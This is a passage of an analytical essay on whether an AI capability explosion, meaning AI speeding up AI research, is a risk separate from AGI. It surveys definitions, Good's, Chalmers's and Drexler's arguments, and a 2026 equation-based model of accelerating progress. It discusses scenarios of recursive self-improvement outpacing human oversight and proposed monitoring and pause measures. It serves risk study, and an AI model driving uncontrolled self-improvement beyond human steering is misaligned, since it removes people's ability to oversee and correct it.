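# Whether an AI capability explosion is a separate risk from artificial general intelligence

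## What counts as AGI, a capability explosion and an overload

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within the next decade. The paper was written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, one of those organisations. A capability explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen within months or less.

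People often conflate AGI and a capability explosion. In the familiar story, a machine reaches human level, improves itself, and soon surpasses every human. If that is right, the explosion is a consequence of AGI, and a plan for AGI might cover both. But if an explosion can begin without AGI, a government watching carefully for AGI could still miss the explosion.

Much of the worry about speed is about overload, the state in which AI output, decisions or changes arrive faster than people and institutions can check, understand or direct them. AGI, an explosion and an overload are measured differently. AGI is a level of ability, which a good enough test could establish on a single day. An explosion is a rate of change, so detecting it takes tests at several dates. Overload is a relation between what AI systems produce and what people can handle, so detecting it requires measuring people's capacity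 as well as AI output.

### Definitions of AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine candidates, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the claim that the chatbots of 2023 already qualified. Many of them didn't specify which tasks count or which people the machine has to match. The group replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates a system on breadth, the range of tasks it can do, and depth, its performance as a percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. They compare a system's written English, for example, only with that of people fluent in English.

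Morris and colleagues rank AGI by how well a system performs on most cognitive tasks. A "Competent AGI" performs at least at the 50th percentile, "Expert" means the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The lowest level, "Emerging", is roughly that of an unskilled person, and it is where they put ChatGPT and its rivals in September 2023. The scheme doesn't require physical skill or deployment, so a system that could do the work counts even if nobody lets it. The group did not build a test and hesitated to say what share of tasks a system must pass. Google DeepMind has since returned to the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

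*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...", and scores systems against that standard. The test adopts a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, and divides it into ten domains, including reasoning, mathematics, vision, hearing and several kinds of memory. Each domain is worth 10%, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They also leave earnings out of the definition, because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

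OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online reported that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

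These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a system does every kind of desk work, including bookkeeping and drafting contracts, as well as the median person trained for it, and learns new procedures about as quickly. Morris and colleagues would call it a Competent AGI. It would not meet the charter's definition, because half of accountants would still be better at their job. An employer might object that the system does outperform human accountants, since it works all night for very little money, and the charter's wording leaves unclear whether that counts. Morris and colleagues read that wording as closest to their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile.

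Whether AGI comes before a capability explosion can depend on the definition of AGI. If AI progress sped up sharply while systems were improving from the 50th to the 99th percentile, the explosion would come after AGI on the median definition and before AGI on OpenAI's. People who agreed on the facts could therefore disagree about which came first, so a claim about the order needs to specify which definition it uses.

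### Superintelligence and the speed of getting there

Superintelligence is also a level of capability, higher than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which compares AI with organisations. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less. They use AGI to mean AI that is about as capable as one median human.

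They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. The routes are not mutually exclusive, and their effects could compound. Recursive improvement, the last of the four, leads most directly to an explosion. Years of ordinary scaling could in principle produce superintelligence without an explosion. It is also possible for an explosion to stop well short of superintelligence.

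*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent definition of an explosion: a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper uses the term "intelligence explosion". "Capability explosion" refers to the same event but leaves aside the question of what intelligence is.

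Under this definition, progress that speeds up only because investors bought more chips is not an explosion, because AI has to drive the acceleration. Fast but steady growth does not qualify either, because Chan and colleagues require a qualitative break with the recent trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, larger spending and more efficient algorithms, already grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). If AI progress continued at the pace this growth has supported so far, the results might be startling, but they would not amount to a capability explosion.

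Chan and colleagues concede in a note that a precise operational definition of a capability explosion is "tricky" and leave it to future work. One difficulty is the lack of a single unit for measuring progress. In their supplementary material, they say it is unclear how to weigh a system that does the old tasks more cheaply against one that does new tasks, although the mathematical models of the feedback loop need one quantity for both. Another difficulty is that the phrase "would otherwise take" compares actual progress with progress that never happened. "Years into months" is also imprecise. Five years of advances in six months would surely count, but eighteen months of advances in twelve might not. Chan and colleagues propose indicators to watch, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, but they set no threshold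 for either. Well-informed people could therefore disagree during an explosion about whether one was under way.

### Overload

The idea of overload is older than most of the ideas discussed here. Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a talk on it that was published as *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume lettuce, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost therefore falls on the reader. In a passage that Conversable Economist reprinted in *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon describes asking his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The result alarmed them, but none of them cancelled their subscriptions.

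The newspaper example illustrates an information-processing limit, meaning that people can attend to, read and check only so much. Checking usually takes the longest. A bank statement takes a minute to read and perhaps an hour to compare with the receipts.

Management limits are limits on deciding, supervising and correcting, and they can apply even when the information is perfect. A head cook with four cooks under her can taste what they make, send a dish back and show somebody how to fix the sauce. With forty cooks and an accurate report on every plate, she would know exactly which dishes are bad, but most of them would still go out to the tables. She would need deputies, a shorter menu or fewer orders, because more reports would not help. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, used Simon's work on the limits of human thinking to explain why an organisation's form depends on how uncertain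 its tasks are. On that view, the capacity to manage depends partly on design, and people can increase it.

AI can loosen one limit and tighten the other. Simon's rule was that a new information system lightens the load on everyone else only if it takes in more than it puts out. An assistant that turns two hundred pages into one meets this test if somebody can trust the page, but one that turns a single request into two hundred pages fails it, however good the pages are. Genewein and colleagues expect large groups of AI agents to produce more than people could ever consume in full, and they list how people could still steer such groups as a question that needs research. Steering is a separate problem from reading everything, because a manager may steer well by sampling the work if she can stop it when a sample turns out badly.

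Overload depends on society's capacity to adapt as well as on the speed of progress, so the same burst of progress can cause it in one field and not in another. Chan and colleagues discuss it as growth that outpaces society's capacity to steer and adapt, and treat it as a possible effect of an explosion rather than part of the definition. In their biology example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. In computer security, attack and defence might both move at machine speed and keep pace, although slow human procedures could still hold the defenders back. In 2023, Morris and colleagues made a related distinction between the risks that belong to each level of AGI and the danger that systems might pass from level to level faster than regulation or diplomacy could follow.

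### Three tests of a distinct risk

Two dangers can be closely linked and still deserve separate treatment. Earthquakes cause most tsunamis, but most earthquakes don't cause one, and a landslide can cause a tsunami without an earthquake. A coastal town also needs strong buildings for earthquakes, and sirens and a path to high ground for tsunamis. The same three tests apply to AGI and a capability explosion: whether the first can happen without the second, whether the second can happen without the first, and whether they require different preparations.

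On the definitions above, neither AGI nor a capability explosion entails the other. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that can arrive before or after AGI. One is "Recursive AI", which could run the whole of AI research and development without human input. It would not need to keep a musical beat or recognise a voice, both of which count towards their AGI score. Conversely, a system with the abilities of a well-educated adult could appear while progress stays steady. The charter's definition brings the two closer, because AI research is economically valuable work and a system that outperformed people at most such work would probably be good at it. But being good at research is not the same as accelerating progress. A difference in definition is the easiest test of separateness to pass and the least informative, since two things can differ in meaning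 and still always occur together.

Whether AGI and a capability explosion can occur separately is an empirical question that definitions can't settle. For AGI to arrive without an explosion, something would have to hold back the feedback loop, such as a lack of computing power for experiments. An explosion without AGI would require systems that excel at AI research but remain poor at much else. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is digital and has many clear measures of success. They also say AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general.

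Overload needs its own entry because it may have causes other than AGI or a capability explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe a future in which the best systems stop improving and today's abilities only get cheaper. If the computing cost of a fixed job fell to a quarter of its previous level every year, work that now costs a billion dollars would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Even without AGI or an explosion, machines could then produce more output than the people meant to check it could handle.

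**Do they need different warning signs and countermeasures?** In practice, the question is whether a government that had taken every sensible measure against one danger would still need to act on the other. For AGI, the natural warning sign is the result of a broad test of ability, and one response is to limit how much a system may do by itself. Morris and colleagues stress that ability makes autonomy possible but doesn't require it. For an explosion, Chan and colleagues want companies to report warning signs that are found mostly inside those companies. The measures they suggest include a cap on how far capabilities may rise within a given period and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. A regulator could apply either measure without deciding whether a system was AGI.

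People show signs of overload when they leave reports unopened, skip checks, and let errors stand for weeks because everyone who could correct them is busy. One old remedy is a rule Simon learned from his father, never to sign in the presence of a salesman, which gives a slow thinker until the next day to find the flaw in a fast talker's argument. Waiting a day works less well if the situation has changed by morning, so Chan and colleagues want governments to write their emergency plans before an explosion starts. They also propose an independent auditor inside an AI company, who could monitor for AGI, an explosion and overload together by reporting on what the systems can do, how fast they are improving and whether anyone is still reading their work.

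## Good's ultraintelligent machine and Drexler's AI services

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, gave the best-known argument for a capability explosion. It starts from a machine that outdoes people at every kind of thinking. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described how an explosion could happen without such a machine. Both arguments bear on whether AGI must come before an explosion.

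### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From there he needed only a few lines to reach an "intelligence explosion". With some unstated steps added, the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
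2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed this machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can beat that.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.

Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

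Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of them, designing machines. A machine that designed AI systems better than any engineer but couldn't follow a joke or argue a court case wouldn't be ultraintelligent in Good's sense. It could still design a machine better than itself, and the rest of the argument would hold.

Good had come closer to this narrower version six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM. There he required only a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one, and he thought an explosion would clearly follow.

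Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This counts against his estimate of when the machine would arrive, but it is little evidence of what would happen afterwards.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

People often confuse Good's argument with two other ideas that are also called the "singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished the three in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

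*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. The *event horizon*, which Yudkowsky credits to the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the claim that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. In its strong form, nobody can predict that future, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing as well as it does. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop. In its strong form, the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

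Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions of these claims support each other while the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curves of computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that no explosion will bend the curve and that the world after such AI is predictable.

Accelerating change is a long trend, and its mere continuation is not an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. The event horizon depends on how able the machines are, so people could reach it even if superhuman AI took a century of steady work to build. It could also cause a kind of overload unrelated to volume, since a person with plenty of time might still fail to understand a superhuman planner's plan.

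The explosion requires a feedback loop, but the loop doesn't have to run through a computer program. Yudkowsky gives the example of people with brain implants who use their improved minds to design better implants.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers went through Good's reasoning premise by premise. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then needed three premises, each of which assumes that nothing intervenes to stop the process:

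- *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
- *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Good's argument supports only the amplification premise, because it starts with a machine that is already more intelligent than any human. AGI defined by the abilities of the median human is what Chalmers calls AI, one level below Good's machine. Most adults couldn't improve a training algorithm, and neither could a machine that only matched them at everything. So something else has to take AI from average human ability to beyond that of the best human.

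Chalmers answers that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, isn't extendible, because parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a human brain in a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation would only match the original brain more closely. Chalmers thought machine learning was a better candidate, since engineers could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

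The machine-learning case is plausible but not certain. If a system learns by imitating human experts, more of the same training might bring it closer to their level but not beyond it. Its makers would then need another source of feedback, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. However, a system that imitated the best person in every field would surpass any one person in breadth.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more technical objection. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick general method for finding them. McDermott argued that, if they are right, no method is extendible. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) agreed that the belief is probably true but denied that it matters. An explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, which is much less demanding than solving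 every problem of some type quickly.

The extension premise is that better systems will follow AI, but it doesn't specify who will build them. It could therefore be true without an explosion, if human engineers extended the method at their usual pace with no help from the AI.

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered that this might fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above where they started. Later models represent this problem with a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

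Prinz (2013) complained that Chalmers's reasoning proves too much, because it would follow by the same induction that the singularity already exists. This seems to me less damaging than it sounds,

 because the induction starts only once a machine is smarter than its human designers, and no machine has yet met that condition across the board.

Chalmers took "soon after" to mean "within decades", so his conclusion could be true even if superintelligence followed AGI after forty years of steady work, which would not be a capability explosion. He thought "within years" would be reasonable too, but that requires the additional premise that the machines run on hardware much faster than a brain. Speed and intelligence are logically independent, and he treated them separately. He quotes an old argument of Yudkowsky's that requires machine researchers to become faster but not more intelligent. They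 double their own speed after two years, then after one more year, then after another six months, and so on, with the total time approaching four years.

Finally, a machine may be able to build its successor but not do it, in which case AGI would exist without an explosion. Chalmers calls anything that could prevent an explosion a "defeater", such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or a lack of interest among people or machines. He thought lack of motivation and deliberate prevention were the most likely. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

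### An explosion without general intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, especially in machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the concept of intelligence, and his version is more relevant to whether an explosion needs AGI.

Let G(x) be how much of some particular ability a system x has, for example skill at programming. Let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could build. The ability is "self-amplifying" if two things are true:

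- The starting system can build something better than itself, so G′(x) > G(x).
- Gains carry over at least in proportion. If one system has 10% more G than another, the best system it can build has at least 10% more G than the best system the other can build.

Suppose that human programmers can build a machine with δ times their own skill, where δ is greater than 1. If that machine can build one with at least δ times its own skill, and each later machine can do the same, then after n generations the skill is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. This calculation doesn't require the machines to be good at anything except programming.

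Most people care about programming skill, G, only as a means to some other ability, H, such as curing diseases or waging war. H will explode along with G only if enough G reliably brings more H, or if machines with enough G can build other machines that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer who knows no chemistry may still write a program that predicts how molecules behave. Chalmers thought it was an open question how strong such connections are, but he suspected they would be strong enough to make an explosion interesting.

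So the loop can start without a general intelligence, but generality affects how far the consequences spread. If programming improved a thousandfold and nothing else improved, computer security would change radically, while hospitals might change very little.

Chalmers allowed that the process could start with a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better successors. He added that it isn't obvious any such system exists.

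### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described what such a loop might look like in an ordinary industry. He began with research and development, which is where AI systems come from. That work consists of many tasks, including inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. The tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a worker who can do everything. If people can automate any given set of human tasks, they can eventually automate all of these.

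Suppose one AI system proposes changes to a training algorithm, another writes the tests, and a third searches for a better chip layout. Improving any one of them can help engineers improve the others. As AI takes over more of the tasks, the cycle gets shorter. The improvement happens across the whole collection of tools, people and companies, without any machine rewriting itself.

Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client with limited time and resources. He uses translation as an example of a service that could know a great deal without becoming dangerous. A superb translator might need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but each job would still consist of turning one text into another. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could supply new abilities as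 people needed them. Drexler summarized this idea as the "C" in CAIS doing the work of the "G" in AGI, on a slide in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk he gave in Puerto Rico in January 2019.

On Drexler's account, an explosion could come before AGI even if we count the whole collection of services as one system. The complete collection could be called AGI, since it can do or learn to do any task, even if no single part of it is general. Drexler would largely agree, since he presents CAIS as a model of general intelligence. But the collection becomes comprehensive only at the end, and the loop can begin to speed up once services cover enough of AI research, before anyone has automated law or architecture.

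He argued against starting with a self-improving agent mostly because it would be difficult to build. An engineer would have to put all the abilities of an AI laboratory into a single system and also make it act independently in the world. Combining those abilities in one system doesn't make any of them simpler. He therefore expected such agents to be possible products of advanced AI development, but didn't think that development required them.

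Drexler still saw risks in an explosion. He warned that accidents, crime, military instability and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expect, and that the services could help somebody build a dangerous agent. Rapid progress could create these risks even in a world without an AGI agent.

He was more optimistic about overload. He thought basic research could run very fast with little human guidance, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world until someone builds an application with it. He expected people to concentrate on the applications, where their advice is part of making a useful product. He also saw little pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines, since people can evaluate strategic advice and speed matters less than in a battle or a market.

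That last point seems weaker during an explosion. If a company's competitors gain years of progress within months, a strategy may be out of date before the board finishes discussing it. Drexler's reassurance works best when people still have time to think, which they lack when they are overloaded.

### Would integrated agents win?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler and wrote a reply, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He accepted much of it, and was sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to do most of a lawyer's work without understanding law as lawyers do.

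Ngo's main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to constantly update his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how to split that between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. Engineers could let the services learn their own ways of working together, but then people might no longer know what each one does. Many services would also need similar abilities, so it would be more efficient to merge them.

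Ngo expected efficiency to push people out as well. Shareholders have no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on one system's advice or another's execution. Removing the chief executive leaves a combined system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Chalmers had raised a similar doubt years earlier. He thought the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence, and that a world of deliberately limited systems would be unstable because someone would eventually build a system without those limits.

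These are good reasons to expect unified agents at some point, but weaker reasons to think that an explosion must wait for them. A clumsy collection of services could speed up AI research, and that research could then produce the agents that replace it. To show that the explosion needs AGI, a critic would have to argue that AI research can't be split into manageable tasks. Ngo's point about holding a whole subject in mind is relevant here, because choosing a research direction is probably more like writing his essay than translating a page.

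### What general-purpose models changed

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 about a month after Drexler's report. Companies went on to build single models that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, whereas Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide such services.

He has since acknowledged that this surprised him and that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought, which weakens his argument from difficulty. But he points out that companies adapt a general model to a particular role through extra training or instructions, so generality can make specialisation easier. He still sees no persuasive case for building one powerful agent when a team of task-focused ones could do the same work, though he expects people to build single powerful agents anyway. One reason is that some customers want to give a machine a broad goal, such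 as making money, rather than buy a particular service.

Today's systems support some parts of Drexler's account better than others. He was wrong about specialised components, since a single model now does work he would have spread across many. Ngo's expectation that learned abilities would outperform divisions of labour designed by people looks better in retrospect.

Drexler was right that a system can remain competent after it stops learning. He imagined a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories, and argued that we would still call the scientist intelligent. GPT-5, which scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, is in a similar position. A developer can train a model, test it and then release a fixed version to millions of people, much as Drexler described.

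Drexler also seems to have been right about where improvement happens. AI companies improve their models through a process that involves researchers, older models, testing software and large data centres. This looks more like the industry Drexler described than like Good's machine designing its successor.

The systems fit neither picture very well. They are far broader than a translation service, but GPT-5 was well short of AGI on the same test. The companies' own records can help show whether systems this uneven can take over AI research.

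### Karnofsky's PASTA

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a milestone in 2021 that avoids much of the dispute over agents and services. He called it PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is an AI system, or a collection of them, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

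Karnofsky wanted to avoid arguments about whether a machine is truly general. He thought something narrower than AGI could still cause explosive scientific progress, and that this would be enough to make this century the most important in history. A machine that ran every stage of research would count as PASTA even if it failed parts of a broad AGI test, but one that impressed people in conversation would not if it couldn't bring an experiment to a useful conclusion.

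PASTA is still a level of ability, so reaching it wouldn't by itself show that progress had sped up. Scientists might spend years waiting for clinical trials or new telescopes, however good the ideas were. PASTA is also demanding in some respects, because much of science involves physical work with cells, chemicals and instruments, while most AI research takes place on computers.

An explosion could begin once AI has automated a smaller part of the work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, from training new models, while chip production has the longest, from building new factories. If the software loop were strong enough, AI abilities could begin to explode while people were still doing most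 of the world's laboratory work. PASTA would then arrive during the explosion or because of it.

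## The 2026 model of AI research that speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues express something close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis as an equation with two numbers that researchers can try to estimate from data. The equation comes from economics, where it relates research to the growth of technology in general. Here it describes what would happen after AI systems had taken over all AI research, with no new computing hardware.

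### The equation

Call the quality of AI software A. This covers algorithms, training data, code and everything else about an AI system apart from its chips. Call the amount of research labour E. Software then improves at the speed

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.6 at λ = 0.7, perhaps because some of them unknowingly run the same experiment. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff and β = 1, the percentage growth rate of software quality halves each time quality doubles.

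As long as people do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation, Chan and colleagues set E = kA, where k is a constant, so doubling software quality doubles the workforce. If A means efficiency, this follows almost directly, because the same data centre can run twice as many copies of a system that needs half the computing power. If A means capability, the new systems are better rather than more numerous, and we have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. Chan and colleagues concede that this assumption is questionable.

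Putting kA in place of E gives a percentage growth rate of

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates when r is above 1, keeps a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

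The ratio r is also the number of times the output doubles when the total research done so far doubles, as *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains without equations. At r = 1.4, doubling all the AI research ever done would double software quality 1.4 times, making it about 2.6 times as good. This is why researchers can estimate r from the years when people did all the work.

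Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simplified version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down even though the workforce has doubled.

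### Seventeen months or nine years

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues averaged estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the series:

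4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, r is below 1. λ − β is then −0.3, so each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both cases.

| Doubling | Quality afterwards | Length at r ≈ 1.39 | Total time | Length at r = 0.7 | Total time |
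|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 months | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 4× | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 3rd | 8× | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
| 5th | 32× | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| 9th | 512× | 0.5 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 107.0 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. The first doubling takes the same time in both, and the second ends two months earlier in one than in the other. The ninth doubling ends after 17 months in one case and almost nine years in the other.

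If the accelerating case continued forever, its doublings would take about 19 months in total, and A would then be infinite. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. World population growth also accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

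Both columns of the table also start at today's pace, leaving out the jump that full automation would probably bring at the outset. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used roughly 500,000 tokens on a job of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

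The equation doesn't reliably predict the size of that jump. Taken literally, it implies that a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 126 times as fast at λ = 0.7 and nearly 16,000 times as fast at λ = 1.40. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two months. They also warn that the first systems able to do everything might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would at first do the work of a few thousand people.

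With a jump of the size they guess, even r = 0.7 would bring a year of very fast progress. They start with a doubling time of one month, followed by doublings of 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. That is a roughly thirtyfold improvement in about ten months. At six months per doubling, the same improvement would have taken two and a half years. (Their doublings lengthen by 35% rather than 23% because they leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 1.43. The ratio is the same, but the difference between the two numbers is bigger.)

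Two and a half years of progress in ten months arguably meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion, which is years of advances compressed into months. So a short explosion could happen even if r is not above 1, the condition for progress to keep accelerating after full automation.

### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Each has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Two of the three include values below 1, where progress fades.

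The average λ of 1.40 also looks suspicious. It means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that hold research back, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat 1 as the maximum for λ. If we cap λ at 1 and keep r the same, the 17 months become about 23, which hardly changes the conclusion. But if we keep β at 1.01 instead, r falls to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears.

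The number may be this high partly because computing power grew at the same time as the research workforce, so some gains that look like the work of researchers may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of computing power but fairly small ones at low levels. Chan and colleagues accept that this raises estimates of r, and that the true value would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

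Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which an AI system learns from a large body of data, and leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and better tools. They may also undervalue capability. A thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has, so a smarter system could be worth more than the model allows.

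Some errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Their estimates concern the efficiency of training, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the table.

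After weighing most of these points, Eth and Davidson put r between roughly 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays constant. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think there is about an even chance that software progress would accelerate by itself. This estimate seems reasonable given such weak data, and it is more cautious than Chan and colleagues' worked example might suggest.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

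In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The philosopher David Thorstad relies heavily on this pattern in his case against the singularity. If good ideas keep getting harder to find, each improvement should take a self-improving system more work than the last.

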